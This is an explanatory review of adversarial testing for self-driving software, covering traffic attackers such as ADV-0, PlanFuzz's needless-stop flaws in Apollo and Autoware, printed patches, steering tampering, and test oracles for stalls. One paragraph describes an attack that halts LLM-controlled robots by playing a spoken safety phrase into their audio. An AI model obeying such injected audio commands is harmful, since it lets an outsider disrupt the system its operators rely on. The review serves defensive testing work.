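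The size of the rule's lead is unclear. Nie and colleagues ran another test on 100 held-out scenes, again including PPO agents trained only on recorded traffic. ADV-0 and CAT performed much as before. ADV-0 had a crash rate of 42 per cent and a return of 38.3, and CAT had a crash rate of 38 per cent and a return of 41.3. The hand-written rule's crash rate was only 38 per cent, a little over half its earlier rate, and its return was 36.6. Nie and colleagues do not explain the difference.

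In that test, the rule and CAT caused crashes equally often, but the rule lowered the agent's return by 4.6 points more. The extra loss must come from earlier crashes or from failures without a crash. An attacker that only gets in the way may therefore cause some of the same failures as one that estimates the return.

The comparison also includes the replay ego, but its returns are hard to reconcile with the reward formula. The AdvTrajOpt attacker hit it in 69.6 per cent of runs, and its average return was 3.1. A run with a crash cannot score much below −10, so the runs without one must have averaged 33 points at most. Yet the same ego averaged about 48 against two weaker attackers, even with crashes included. The returns in this column were probably calculated some other way, and I would not rely on them.

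### How far the larger comparison supports the small one

If ADV-0 causes many failures without a crash, the ego should lose more return under it than the crashes alone would explain. We can check this by dividing the return the ego loses under each attacker by the number of collisions that attacker adds compared with recorded traffic.

The trained agent loses 47 points per added collision under CAT, 52 under ADV-0 and 51 under the hand-written rule, so ADV-0 hardly stands out. The difference is clearer for the rule-based ego, which loses 44 points per added collision under ADV-0, 34 under CAT and 35 under the hand-written rule. But that ego loses 81 under AdvTrajOpt, which adds few collisions, so a high ratio is not unique to attackers that minimise return.

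The same calculation for the 20 scenes, with random traffic as the baseline, gives 33 points per added collision for the collision-only rule and 67 for the proxy score. The evidence of non-collision failures is strong in these scenes but weak in the larger comparison.

A test of ADV-0 by Nie and colleagues before its preference update supports the same conclusion. The update trains the model to propose more harmful trajectories. Without it, ADV-0 and CAT both choose from the trajectories of the same pretrained traffic model, DenseTNT, and differ mainly in that CAT looks for collisions and ADV-0 for low returns. ADV-0 caused collisions in 36.3 per cent of the trained agent's runs and left the agent with a return of 42.0, compared with 36.8 per cent and 42.3 for CAT. Against the rule-based ego, ADV-0 caused fewer collisions than CAT and left the return 2.2 points higher. Choosing by return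 instead of collision made practically no difference for the trained agent, and ADV-0 gained its lead only with the preference update.

I think the most likely explanation is that the attacker can only choose from the trajectories the traffic model generates. An ordinary model may generate few that stall the ego without hitting it, and the update may add more. The update raised the share of attacks with a critically short time to collision from 54 to 69 per cent, and the share with unusual patterns of movement from 14 to 25 per cent.

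The egos also differ. In the 20 scenes, the ego was training against the attacker and may have learned to avoid collisions by stopping. The trained agent in the larger comparison had never encountered an attacker, so it had less reason to learn caution. If this difference affects the results, non-collision failures should become more common as driving agents get better at avoiding crashes. Nie and colleagues could test this by reporting the 20-scene results for each point in training, using data they already have.

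Nie and colleagues say that the attacker adapts to the weaknesses of a particular driver, but there is less evidence for this. The ADV-0 results in the table are averages over six versions of the attacker, each tuned against egos trained with a different learning algorithm. The trained agent's return was between 38.5 and 39.7 against all six. This agent had learned with PPO, but the version tuned against PPO egos was one of the two least effective. The differences are small enough to be chance, which suggests that the update makes the attacker more dangerous to drivers in general.

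### What counts as a non-collision failure

The paper does not define the kind of failure that its most important result measures, and gives only examples: stalls, path deviations and driving off the road. It does not state how long the ego vehicle must stand still, how far it must stray or how much of its route it must leave unfinished for a run to count. It also does not divide the 21 per cent into stalls, deviations and road departures, so the rate at which the attack causes stalls is unknown.

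The distinction matters because a car that leaves the road has effectively had an accident. Other results in the paper give a confusing hint about how often this happened. In recorded traffic, agents trained with ADV-0 crashed in 16 per cent of runs and had an average safety cost of 0.48. The cost is 1 for a violation, and a crash or a road departure ends the run. Subtracting the crashes leaves 0.32, which should mean that the agents left the road in 32 per cent of runs. Against the attacker, the same subtraction gives 31 per cent.

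If this reading is right, the attack did not push more cars off the road. The non-collision failures in the 20 scenes could hardly include road departures, since random traffic produced only 7 per cent, so they would be mostly stalls and deviations. But the reading may be wrong, and only a published definition would settle it. The path planners that Nie and colleagues also tested had average costs above 1, which should be impossible if the first violation ends the run.

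The short scenes make it harder to tell a stall from a long hesitation. If the attacking car reaches the ego car after four seconds, only five seconds remain to observe a stall, so some of the failures may be hesitations that would have ended just after the recording stopped.

We also do not know how far the results carry over to other driving systems. The tested agents did not use camera images, and Nie and colleagues list extending the method to vision as an open challenge, along with its dependence on accurate simulators. A camera-based system might misjudge the attacking car's speed or lose sight of it, and either error could make stalls more or less common.

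### Replication and similar measurements

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated these failure rates. Nie and colleagues have not released their code, but their paper gives the training settings in detail and the code for *CAT* is public, so another group could rebuild much of the experiment. That group would still have to define its own criterion for a non-collision failure, and its rates might differ for that reason alone.

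Other work from 2026 mostly measures failures other than stalls and path deviations. In *Dynasto* (2026), the adversary earns more reward the closer it gets to the ego, plus a bonus for a collision that passes a plausibility test. *KG-ASG* (2026) has a broader list of aims, which includes near misses, emergency braking, failed avoidance and collisions, but not making the car stop and stay stopped. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is also about collisions. It criticises existing methods for treating the collision itself as the goal, because they mix crashes the ego should have avoided with crashes nobody could have avoided.

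*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related work, and its team overlaps with that of ADV-0. It also uses Waymo scenes and starts from the same game, in which the attacker minimises the ego's return. However, its attacker chooses trajectories by looking for the highest likelihood of a collision among scenes that a good driver could handle. The switch from return back to collision is a little surprising, given how strongly the ADV-0 paper argues against it.

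Mei and colleagues use a criterion that ADV-0 lacks. To test whether a good driver could handle a scene, they run an expert controller that knows in advance how the other vehicles will move. The scene counts as solvable if the expert avoids collisions and completes at least a set share of the route, so an expert that stays safe but gets stuck has failed. They use this rule to label the attacker's candidate trajectories, then train their traffic model to favour the solvable ones over the unsolvable ones. The same rule would work just as well for the ego under attack. A run without a collision that falls short of the required share of the route would count as a non-collision failure, with a threshold that other researchers could check.

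## Other attacks that stop a driving agent or push it off its path

Before ADV-0, researchers had found several ways to stop a self-driving car or push it off its path, and most of these attacks did not use the car's return. The attacks differ in what the attacker can control. The attacker with the least access only drives another car. Others place objects beside the road, attach a printed pattern to a surface, or change signals inside the vehicle. An attacker with more access can force an outcome more directly, but its success is weaker evidence of how the car would handle ordinary traffic.

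### Adversaries that drive another car

In *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) trained a hostile car at a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Two victim cars had already learned to cross the junction using a forward camera. Sharif and Marijan froze the victims' policies and trained the hostile car against one of the victims for 101 episodes. The hostile car had no access to the victims' camera images or network weights, but it received their actions during training.

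They tried two rewards for the hostile car:

$$\begin{aligned}R_{\text{off-road}}&=(D_{t-1}-D_t)+0.1\,F_t+0.05\,O_t\\R_{\text{collision}}&=R_{\text{off-road}}+5\,C_t\end{aligned}$$

$D_t$ appears to be the distance left to the hostile car's destination, and $F_t$ is the car's forward speed. $O_t$ counts driving off the road or out of the lane, and $C_t$ counts collisions. The terms of the first reward seem to describe the hostile car's own driving, although the reward's name suggests a bonus for pushing victims off the road. Sharif and Marijan write that the hostile car learned to steer off the road for most of its way across the junction.

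The table gives the victims' error rates, averaged over 50 test episodes. Each cell gives the first victim's rate and then the second's, on a scale from 0 (no errors) to 1.

| Victims' errors | No hostile car | Collision reward | Off-road reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving outside the lane | 0.09 / 0.28 | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| Collisions with cars | 0 / 0 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Collisions with other objects | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0 / 0.15 | 0.65 / 0.28 |

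The hostile car without a collision bonus did far more damage and made both victims leave their lanes almost completely. Sharif and Marijan argue that this happened because its odd driving produced camera views the victims had not learned to handle. Gleave and colleagues' humanoid robots beat their opponents in a similar way, with movements that looked aimless.

These failures are hard to separate from crashes. The first collision came after about 14 seconds on average, and a victim knocked out of its lane by a crash may still count as outside it afterward. The comparison between the two rewards is also uneven, because runs with the collision-seeking car tended to stop early after a crash, which left less time for other errors.

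The highway adversary of Srinivasan and colleagues earns points only when a vehicle crashes, so it has no reason to learn to block other cars. Blocking would have been worthwhile if the adversary had been rewarded for lowering the return of the car it attacks. At each step, that car earns 0.5 for accelerating or holding top speed and 0.3 for keeping to the right-hand lane, and it loses 1 in a collision. With 20 steps left, a free car in the right-hand lane would earn 16 points, and a car stuck behind a slow vehicle in that lane would earn 6. A car that crashed at once would end with −1, assuming that the crash ends the run. An attacker that minimised the return would therefore do better to block the car than to try to make it crash, unless the attempt had more than about a 59 per cent chance of success. This assumes that blocking always works and that a failed attempt at a crash leaves the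 car free.

*Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (Gupta, Coleman and Siegel, 2020) reports blocking as an unintended result. Its adversary starts some distance from the ego, facing it, and is trained mainly to hit the ego as hard as possible. It also earns reward for getting close and for driving fast along its lane. Three further terms keep its driving orderly: a penalty for straying far from a planned route, a reward for approaching the ego's starting point and a penalty for sharp steering. Without these terms, the adversary learned to drive in circles at top speed in the middle of the road, blocking the ego's way.

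Gupta and colleagues kept the terms in because they expected this behaviour to produce many collisions but little variety in the training data. The adversary had no reward for delaying the ego. It blocked the road because a circling car is hard to pass without a crash. An attacker rewarded only for collisions can thus obstruct traffic as a side effect, but it gains only if the ego hits the obstruction. The ego's own reward in this study includes a penalty for very low speed, so an attacker that minimised the ego's return would have gained whether the ego crashed or stopped.

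### Objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that developers can install on real vehicles. They found that a cardboard box can make either system stop the car, even when the box lies entirely outside the lane.

They call this kind of weakness semantic denial of service. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a website or other service unavailable, for example by flooding it with requests. In the semantic version, the car's software keeps running normally but makes a bad driving decision. Wan and colleagues define it as turning a normal decision into an overly cautious one, so that the trip fails or goes much worse. The car may brake to an emergency or permanent stop, or give up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

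The attack targets the behavioural planner, the part of the software that chooses between actions such as cruising, stopping and changing lanes. In Apollo and Autoware, this planner is a set of hand-written rules, so it has no reward or return. Wan and colleagues expected such rules to err towards caution, because one fatal crash can do a company far more harm than many needless stops. They cite a video of a Waymo car held up for more than ten minutes by traffic cones that did not block its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner, but had no official explanation.

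Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add only ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other cars, all of which must follow traffic rules. The attacker cannot interfere with the car's sensors or software. PlanFuzz, their tool for finding weaknesses, has much more access because they built it for developers who can read and modify the planner's source code.

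### How PlanFuzz finds a needless stop

PlanFuzz needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding which runs count as failures, that can tell a needless stop from a correct one. Wan and colleagues wrote rules called planning invariants, each of which has three parts: a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner should keep up as long as those conditions hold. For following a lane, the invariant has this form:

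$$\bigwedge_{x\in O}\text{harmless}(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,\text{Stop}$$

In words, if every object $x$ in the scene $O$ is harmless, the car must not stop. A box or a parked bicycle is harmless if it lies completely outside the lanes the car plans to use. Pedestrians are harmless if they stay off the road and show no intention of entering it. Another vehicle is harmless if it follows the car or stays in its own lane. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook, and wrote invariants for eight situations, from lane changes to parking.

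The conditions rule out trivial attacks. A box in the middle of the lane would stop the car, but the box isn't harmless, so the stop would not count. The conditions also limit what PlanFuzz can find. A car that turns across the ego's path breaks them, so a stall at that moment would not violate the invariant. A stall would count only if the ego still had not moved after that car had driven off.

PlanFuzz searches for object placements that make the planner stop even though the invariant holds. Random placement rarely succeeds, and the planner's output gives little guidance because it stays at "go" until it switches straight to "stop". PlanFuzz uses a genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes to a set of arrangements, combines them and keeps the best. If a change puts an object somewhere that breaks the conditions, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest permitted position.

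PlanFuzz ranks the arrangements by how close the planner's program came to running the code that orders a stop. This distance depends on which branches the program took and how close the numbers compared at each branch were to changing the result. If the code orders a stop when the free width falls below 2.11 metres, an arrangement that leaves 2.3 metres ranks above one that leaves 2.6, although the planner keeps driving in both cases.

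Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of PlanFuzz helped. From suitable starting scenes, the full tool took 46 seconds on average to expose a flaw. It took about 4.5 times as long without the distance measure and 3.6 times as long without the step that enforces the conditions. A general-purpose testing tool that lacked both found nothing in 24 hours. PlanFuzz had already succeeded in all the starting scenes, so the times are useful for comparing methods but do not predict how long a search of a new planner would take.

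### Nine flaws and a lane that looks blocked

PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners: those of Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.

| Situation | System | What triggers the flaw | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Obstacle outside the lane | Stops permanently |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Obstacle outside the lane | Stops permanently |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicle moving outside the lane | Makes an emergency stop |
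| Changing lane | Apollo | Vehicle outside the target lane | Gives up the lane change and may never arrive |
| Passing a parked vehicle | Apollo | Another object in front of that vehicle | Stops permanently |
| Passing a parked vehicle | Apollo | Obstacle off the road | Stops permanently |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian standing still | Stops permanently |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Apollo | Pedestrian leaving the junction | Makes an emergency stop, possibly a permanent one |
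| Crossing at a stop sign | Apollo | Bicycle parked off the road | Stops permanently |

Wan and colleagues count seven of the nine flaws as able to cause a permanent stop. They include the case of the pedestrian leaving the junction, where a permanent stop is possible but not certain. They checked all nine flaws by hand and found no false alarms. All the flaws from Apollo 5.0 were also present in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

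The first flaw in the table comes from a fixed safety buffer. Apollo's planner works out how much of the lane's width is free and compares it with the width of the car, which it takes to be 2.11 metres. For each stationary object near the lane, it adds a margin of 0.4 metres on the side facing the car. In a narrow city lane of 2.7 metres with an object just outside each edge, it calculates a free width of

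$$2.7-2\times0.4=1.9\text{ metres}$$

This is less than 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. If the road has no other lane, the car stops and stays there because the objects do not move.

All 2.7 metres are actually free, and a car in the middle of the lane would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. The planner adds no margin at the lane markings, so without the objects it compares 2.7 metres with 2.11 and drives on. The two objects take up none of the lane but reduce the planner's estimate of the free width by 0.8 metres. Autoware uses a larger buffer of 1.2 metres, which can make even a 3.5-metre lane appear to have only 1.1 metres free.

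The stop-sign flaw is in how Apollo handles four-way stops, where it lets vehicles that arrived earlier go first and keeps a list of those it is waiting for. It decides which vehicles are waiting by their distance from the lane, and the threshold is so large that a bicycle parked beside the road can get on the list. The car then stays stopped because the bicycle never goes. The lane-change flaw also comes from a large distance threshold, which makes a car driving behind the ego count as an obstacle in the ego's target lane.

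Wan and colleagues tested three of the flaws on the complete driving software in a simulator. In the Autoware test, the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes and was still there after 30 minutes. They inspected the code and confirmed that the car would never have moved. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked 3.5-metre lane in a car park, past a box and a rubbish bin, and ran Autoware on the sensor data. The planner's output was a stop decision in every frame. Autoware was not controlling the car, but the test shows that the flaw does not depend on simulated sensor data.

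These stops last longer than any ADV-0 could record in nine-second scenes, and they have a different cause. The boxes stay in place, so the planner keeps reacting to them, whereas the hostile car in ADV-0 usually drives on.

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from cautious settings or cautious guesses about what other road users intend. These are hard to fix because shrinking a buffer might cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. Wan and colleagues suggest a buffer that depends on speed, which seems sensible, since a 30-centimetre gap that is comfortable at walking pace would be alarming on a fast road. They leave the design to future work because the right margin also depends on the size of the vehicle and the state of the road.

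### Later work on needless stops

In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) found more such failures in Apollo by rearranging bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside simulated roads, within official guidelines for placing them. They searched for arrangements that made the car break a traffic law, without access to its software's internals. They found violations of 15 of the 24 laws they could test.

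In most of these violations, the car hesitated or failed to proceed, even though the search did not specifically target stops. Sun and colleagues attribute the violations to errors in perception, the part of the software that interprets sensor data. PlanFuzz, by contrast, gave the planner the true position of every object. The same kind of attack can also make a car less cautious. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception system and the car mistook a red light for green.

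In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of Apollo 7.0. They read its code to find how it moves from one driving situation to another, then combined these transitions with different movements of nearby vehicles. Three oracles flagged collisions, immobility and incomplete missions as failures. In 20,635 tests, the researchers found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes.

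Kim and colleagues wrote patches for four of these causes. The patches fixed the problems with no apparent side effects. This is more encouraging than the outlook of Wan and colleagues. However, the total of 520 includes collisions as well as stops, and a flaw in a program's logic is easier to patch than a deliberately chosen safety margin.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes a similar attack on robots controlled by a language model, which halt when someone plays a short safety phrase such as "stop immediately" into their audio channel. Filtering out such phrases would defeat the attack, but the robot would then ignore real emergencies too. Defences that kept the robot from halting often caused other interruptions, such as false alerts or endless waiting. As with Apollo's planner, the attacker exploits caution that is meant to protect people.

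### Printed patches

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) designed printable patterned patches for surfaces such as a road or a wall. The patches target the neural network that interprets the camera image, and were tested in CARLA. The attacker knows the network's weights but cannot change the rest of the car's software or its GPS, and cannot alter the patch once it is in place.

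Their targets were TCP, NEAT and Rails, three complete driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints, a short series of points the car should drive through next, and a conventional controller turns these into steering and throttle commands. Rails predicts the commands directly.

Wong and colleagues gave the attack two separate objectives. To stop a car that follows waypoints, they searched for the pattern that minimises

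$$A_{\text{stop}}=\sum_i\left(x_i^2+y_i^2\right)$$

where $(x_i,y_i)$ is the position of a waypoint relative to the car. The sum is smallest when all the waypoints lie at the car's current position, so that it has nowhere to go. For an agent that outputs commands directly, they maximised braking instead. The steering objective penalised any difference from a speed $v^*$ and a steering angle $s^*$ that the attacker had chosen:

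$$A_{\text{steer}}=\delta\,(v-v^*)^2+\varepsilon\,(s-s^*)^2$$

The weights $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ set the balance between speed and direction. Neither objective contains the agent's return or a term for collisions.

The stopping patch made all three agents halt and fail to complete their routes, though each drove the same road without trouble when there was no patch. Wong and colleagues repeated the test three times against TCP, with the same result. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting and colours, so the car was reacting to the particular pattern and not just to something odd on the road.

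The steering patches failed against the complete TCP and NEAT agents. Wong and colleagues tried to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road and to make it drive straight on at a right-hand bend. The patches changed the direction the networks predicted, but the car stayed on course. Both agents have a rule that compares the predicted direction with the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point.

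When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still took the bend correctly without the rule, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. They calculate that, for TCP, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of the locations in the simulated town.

This protection does not prevent a stop because the rule checks only where the car is heading, and a car standing on its route is not heading the wrong way. Protecting against stalls would require a different rule that detects when the car has stopped without a reason. Wan and colleagues needed planning invariants for this problem.

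Wong and colleagues report steering results for TCP and NEAT but not for Rails, which would have been an informative comparison because it does not use GPS points. They also ran the stopping tests on a single road. The simulator's lighting effects did not apply to the patches, so a printed patch might work less well in changing daylight.

### Tampering with steering and sensor data

An attacker who can reach a car's internal signals can alter its actions without fooling its network. Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, added small disturbances to a simulated car's steering. They measured the damage mainly by path deviation, but the attacker's goal was to make the car hit a neighbouring vehicle from the side while overtaking.

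The attacker carries its own camera or inertial sensor (a device that measures motion) and uses it to choose the moment. It does not alter the victim's sensors and knows nothing about the driving agent's internal design. At each step, the steering command becomes

$$a_t=0.1\,(\Delta_t+\delta_t)+0.9\,a_{t-1},\qquad|\delta_t|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the agent's adjustment, $\delta_t$ is the disturbance and $\varepsilon$ is its permitted size. Commands run from −1 to 1, so even with the maximum $\varepsilon=1$, a single disturbance shifts the command by only 0.1. But 90 per cent of each command carries over to the next. If the agent did not respond, a constant full disturbance would shift the command by $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65, after ten steps, which take one second.

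The attack, using a camera and the largest disturbance, cut the average return of an agent trained by reinforcement learning by 84 per cent, from 345.76 to 55.28. The car usually crashed into the first vehicle it tried to overtake and so lost the reward for the rest of the drive. As in the work of Srinivasan and colleagues, the return fell because of collisions that the attacker had been rewarded for causing. Results with the inertial sensor were slightly weaker and less consistent, since it does not directly detect where the other vehicles are.

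*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, an earlier paper by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, largely the same team, compared the agent trained by reinforcement learning with a modular one that plans a path and uses a feedback controller to follow it. The modular agent kept closer to its path under weak attacks because its controller corrected each error immediately. It was also harder to defeat. Attacks on it usually succeeded once the average disturbance reached about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the other agent, and successful attacks took 1.14 seconds on average instead of 0.87.

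The 2025 paper qualifies this advantage. Its modular agent was precise under weak disturbances but highly vulnerable to strong ones. The agent trained by reinforcement learning withstood strong disturbances better, so Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. A detector compares the car's motion with the motion its commands should produce. When the two differ, it switches on a learned correction alongside the ordinary controller. This reduced path deviation under attack by up to 78 per cent.

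False sensor data can also cause a stop. In a simulated city drive, *FuzzSense* (2025) altered the car's lidar data at various positions. When the altered region was close to the car and in its planned path, the car stopped completely. Braking for an apparent obstacle just ahead is correct, so the fault here lay in the data, not the driving decision.

Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked data deeper inside the software, a list of 97 numbers describing the car's motion, its lane and up to ten nearby road users. Three models used this list to predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps. The attack could change each number by at most 0.05, and it searched for the changes that made the predicted path as wrong as possible.

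Without an attack, the predicted end point was within about 9 centimetres of where the car actually went. A single-step attack raised the error to between 1.9 and 3.0 metres, and a ten-step attack raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. None of the three models was consistently the most robust across the three test junctions.

Mohan and colleagues applied the limit of 0.05 to raw numbers that have different units, so how strict it is depends on the input. A change of 0.05 is negligible for speed in metres per second. For lane curvature, if the unit is the usual one over metres, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore come from changes that were not small in practice.

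The models ran in an Audi Q8 at real junctions, but their predictions did not control it, so no car left its path. A car that followed the false path would have received new data and planned again a moment later, which might have corrected the error or made it worse. The measure also combines errors in direction with errors in distance, so a path that stops 8 metres short counts the same as one that ends 8 metres to the side. Mohan and colleagues do show examples of predicted paths that leave the lane or overshoot a turn.

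### Lowest return or a chosen behaviour

None of the attackers in this table searched for the lowest return.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the search aims for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and Marijan | Another car | Its own progress and off-road driving; collisions in one version | Victims left their lanes and crashed |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Another car | A crash by the ego | Lower return for the ego |
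| Gupta and colleagues | Another car | A hard collision with the ego | Blocking, when three reward terms were missing |
| Wan and colleagues | Objects and road users nearby | A needless stop or an abandoned manoeuvre | Nine flaws in three planners |
| Sun and colleagues | Roadside objects | A broken traffic law | Mostly hesitation or failure to proceed |
| Wong and colleagues | A printed patch | Braking or a chosen steering angle | Three agents stopped; TCP and NEAT resisted steering |
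| Wu and colleagues | Part of the steering command | A side collision | Path deviation and crashes |
| Mohan and colleagues | Numbers inside the software | An error in the predicted path | Predictions up to 8 metres off |

A direct stopping objective is more dependable than the return for testing whether a car can be made to stop. The patches of Wong and colleagues would be the same whatever the penalty for a crash. A return-minimising attacker might cause no stalls at all if that penalty were realistic, as the arithmetic of the ADV-0 reward showed.

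The return covers failures that nobody thought to list. Wan and colleagues had to write invariants for each driving situation, and a car that crawls along an empty lane without ever stopping would not break the lane-following rule above, but it would lose much of its return. However, developers cannot tell from a low return alone whether the car had a good reason to wait, while a stop that breaks a planning invariant is needless by definition. Developers could combine the two by searching for the lowest return only among scenes in which every other road user and object meets PlanFuzz's conditions for being harmless.

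## How driving tests count stalls and path deviations, and why crash counts miss them

A simulated test for driving failures uses a search to generate traffic scenarios and modify the promising ones, and a test oracle to decide whether each run counts as a failure. If both check only for crashes, either can miss a stall, because the search drops scenarios in which nothing comes close to the ego vehicle and the oracle passes every run without a collision.

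In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of success. The ego vehicle must obey the rules under test throughout the run and finish in a target state, such as having crossed the junction. Without the target state, they note, a car can often satisfy the safety rules "by simply not moving forward".

### What the search keeps

AV-Fuzzer, a well-known testing tool, changes the speeds and lane changes of two cars near the ego and favours scenarios in which the ego gets closer to them. Its search would therefore keep a scenario in which the ego passes a car with half a metre to spare and drop one in which the ego stalls permanently 20 metres from the nearest car.

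Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, built a broader tool called DriveFuzz, whose oracle does recognise stalls. Its search still has little reason to look for them. When a run ends without a violation, DriveFuzz scores the driving as

$$\text{score}=-\left(n_{\text{acc}}+n_{\text{brake}}+n_{\text{turn}}+n_{\text{over}}+n_{\text{under}}+\frac{c}{d_{\min}}\right)$$

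The first three counts cover hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turns. The next two cover oversteer and understeer, in which the car turns more or less sharply than the driver steers. The last term grows as $d_{\min}$, the smallest distance to another road user, shrinks. The weight $c$ is adjustable.

The search builds on the scenario with the lowest score. A car that stops gently far from other traffic scores close to zero, the best possible score, so the search passes over that scenario unless the stall is already long enough for the oracle to report. In six-hour tests on Autoware, using the score raised the average number of failures found from 10 to 19, but those 19 came from three bugs that cause collisions, so the experiment does not show that the score helps find stalls.

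In *BehAVExplor*, Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023) included the destination in the search itself. Their tool, which they tried on Apollo, adds up three distances in metres and favours scenarios with a low total:

$$O=D_{\text{car}}+D_{\text{line}}+\max(10-D_{\text{dest}},\,0)$$

$D_{\text{car}}$ is the ego's smallest gap to another vehicle, and $D_{\text{line}}$ is its smallest gap to a line it must not touch, such as a double yellow line or the kerb. $D_{\text{dest}}$ is its distance from the destination when the run ends. An ego that arrives adds 10 to the total, and one that stops 10 metres or more short adds nothing, whether it nearly arrived or never set off. Stopping the ego that far short therefore helps the search as much as bringing another car 10 metres closer.

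### One stalled run, scored four ways

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser, a driving agent that uses cameras and lidar, on a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA. In one run with strong electromagnetic interference simulated in every camera image, the agent covered about 3 metres and then stayed blocked until the simulator ended the run. A crash count would miss this failure because the agent hit nothing, but the distance covered shows it clearly. The attack altered the images instead of the traffic, but a test has to score the stall in the same way as one caused by traffic.

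The table compares this run with a normal one and with a run in which the interference affected only every eleventh image. The returns use the ADV-0 reward without discounting or the speed term.

| Measure | No interference | Every image | Every eleventh image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Route completion | 100% | 0.26% | 100% |
| CARLA driving score | 100 | 0.26 | 21.6 |
| Return | About 1,140 | About 3 | Depends on where the first crash ends the run |

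By collisions alone, the stalled run is as good as the normal one. Time to collision, a common measure of near misses, does no better. It divides the gap to another object by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

When the ego vehicle stands still behind a stationary obstacle, the closing speed is zero, so there is no finite time to collision. A test that flags low times to collision therefore flags nothing unless another vehicle is driving towards the ego.

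The stall shows up in both route completion and the return, but neither measure shows its cause. Interfuser, the other agent in the study, ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route with no attack and no collision, because it drove so slowly and made so many needless precautionary stops. These results come from single runs, and stronger interference did not always do more damage, so they are more useful for illustrating how the measures work than for ranking the agents.

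### DriveFuzz's immobility monitor

DriveFuzz reports a failure when the ego vehicle has not moved for 60 seconds, excluding legitimate stops such as waiting at traffic lights. Two other oracles report collisions and traffic violations, including speeding, running a red light and leaving the lane.

The monitor doesn't count stops at red lights, but it still caught CARLA's built-in driving agent treating stop signs as red lights and waiting for them to turn green. Autoware stopped permanently at the bottom of a steep hill because it misidentified the level road ahead as an obstacle.

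Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs, three of them in the simulator itself. Seven of the 33 could leave the car immobile, and for three of those seven this was the only harm recorded. They list no collision among the effects of eight of the bugs. An oracle that recognised only crashes would have missed all eight, even when given the same scenarios.

In a test of the monitor, the car's controls were switched off in 100 scenarios, and the monitor reported all 100. This shows that the clock works, but the test is easy because a car without controls cannot move. Cases in which a car has some reason to wait are harder.

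### BehAVExplor's destination rule

BehAVExplor reports a failure if the ego vehicle ends the run more than 1 metre from its destination, whatever kept it from arriving. It does not time how long the vehicle stands still. Cheng and colleagues compared the tool with random testing and two earlier search methods, and judged all four by the same three rules. The table adds up the average results of 12-hour tests in four driving situations, two at junctions and two on straight roads.

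| Search method | Collisions | Illegal lines touched | Destination missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22 | 30 | 75 |
| SAMOTA | 13 | 17 | 64 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 27 | 33 | 97 |
| BehAVExplor | 35 | 54 | 155 |

Missed destinations were the most common failure under every method. Once the oracle counted them, even AV-Fuzzer, which searches for close encounters, produced more than three times as many missed destinations as collisions. A car that comes close enough to threaten the ego vehicle often also blocks its way. In this experiment, a search aimed at crashes missed fewer of these failures than an oracle that counted only crashes would have.

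The totals include many mild failures. Apollo sometimes followed a slow car instead of overtaking it, or changed lanes too late and had to take a longer route. It also got into deadlocks, in which its car and another vehicle entered the same space and neither could continue. Cheng and colleagues do not count these cases separately, but they do identify eight distinct kinds of collision and four of missed destination. Random testing did not find the deadlock in any repetition, while AV-Fuzzer and BehAVExplor both did.

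### CARLA's limits and the reward for stopping early

CARLA's public competition uses much looser limits. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the simulator ends a route if the agent takes no action for 180 seconds, strays more than 30 metres from the route or exceeds the time limit. The agent keeps credit only for the distance it has covered. When Wong and colleagues used printed patches to stop three agents, the stops counted as failures to complete the route.

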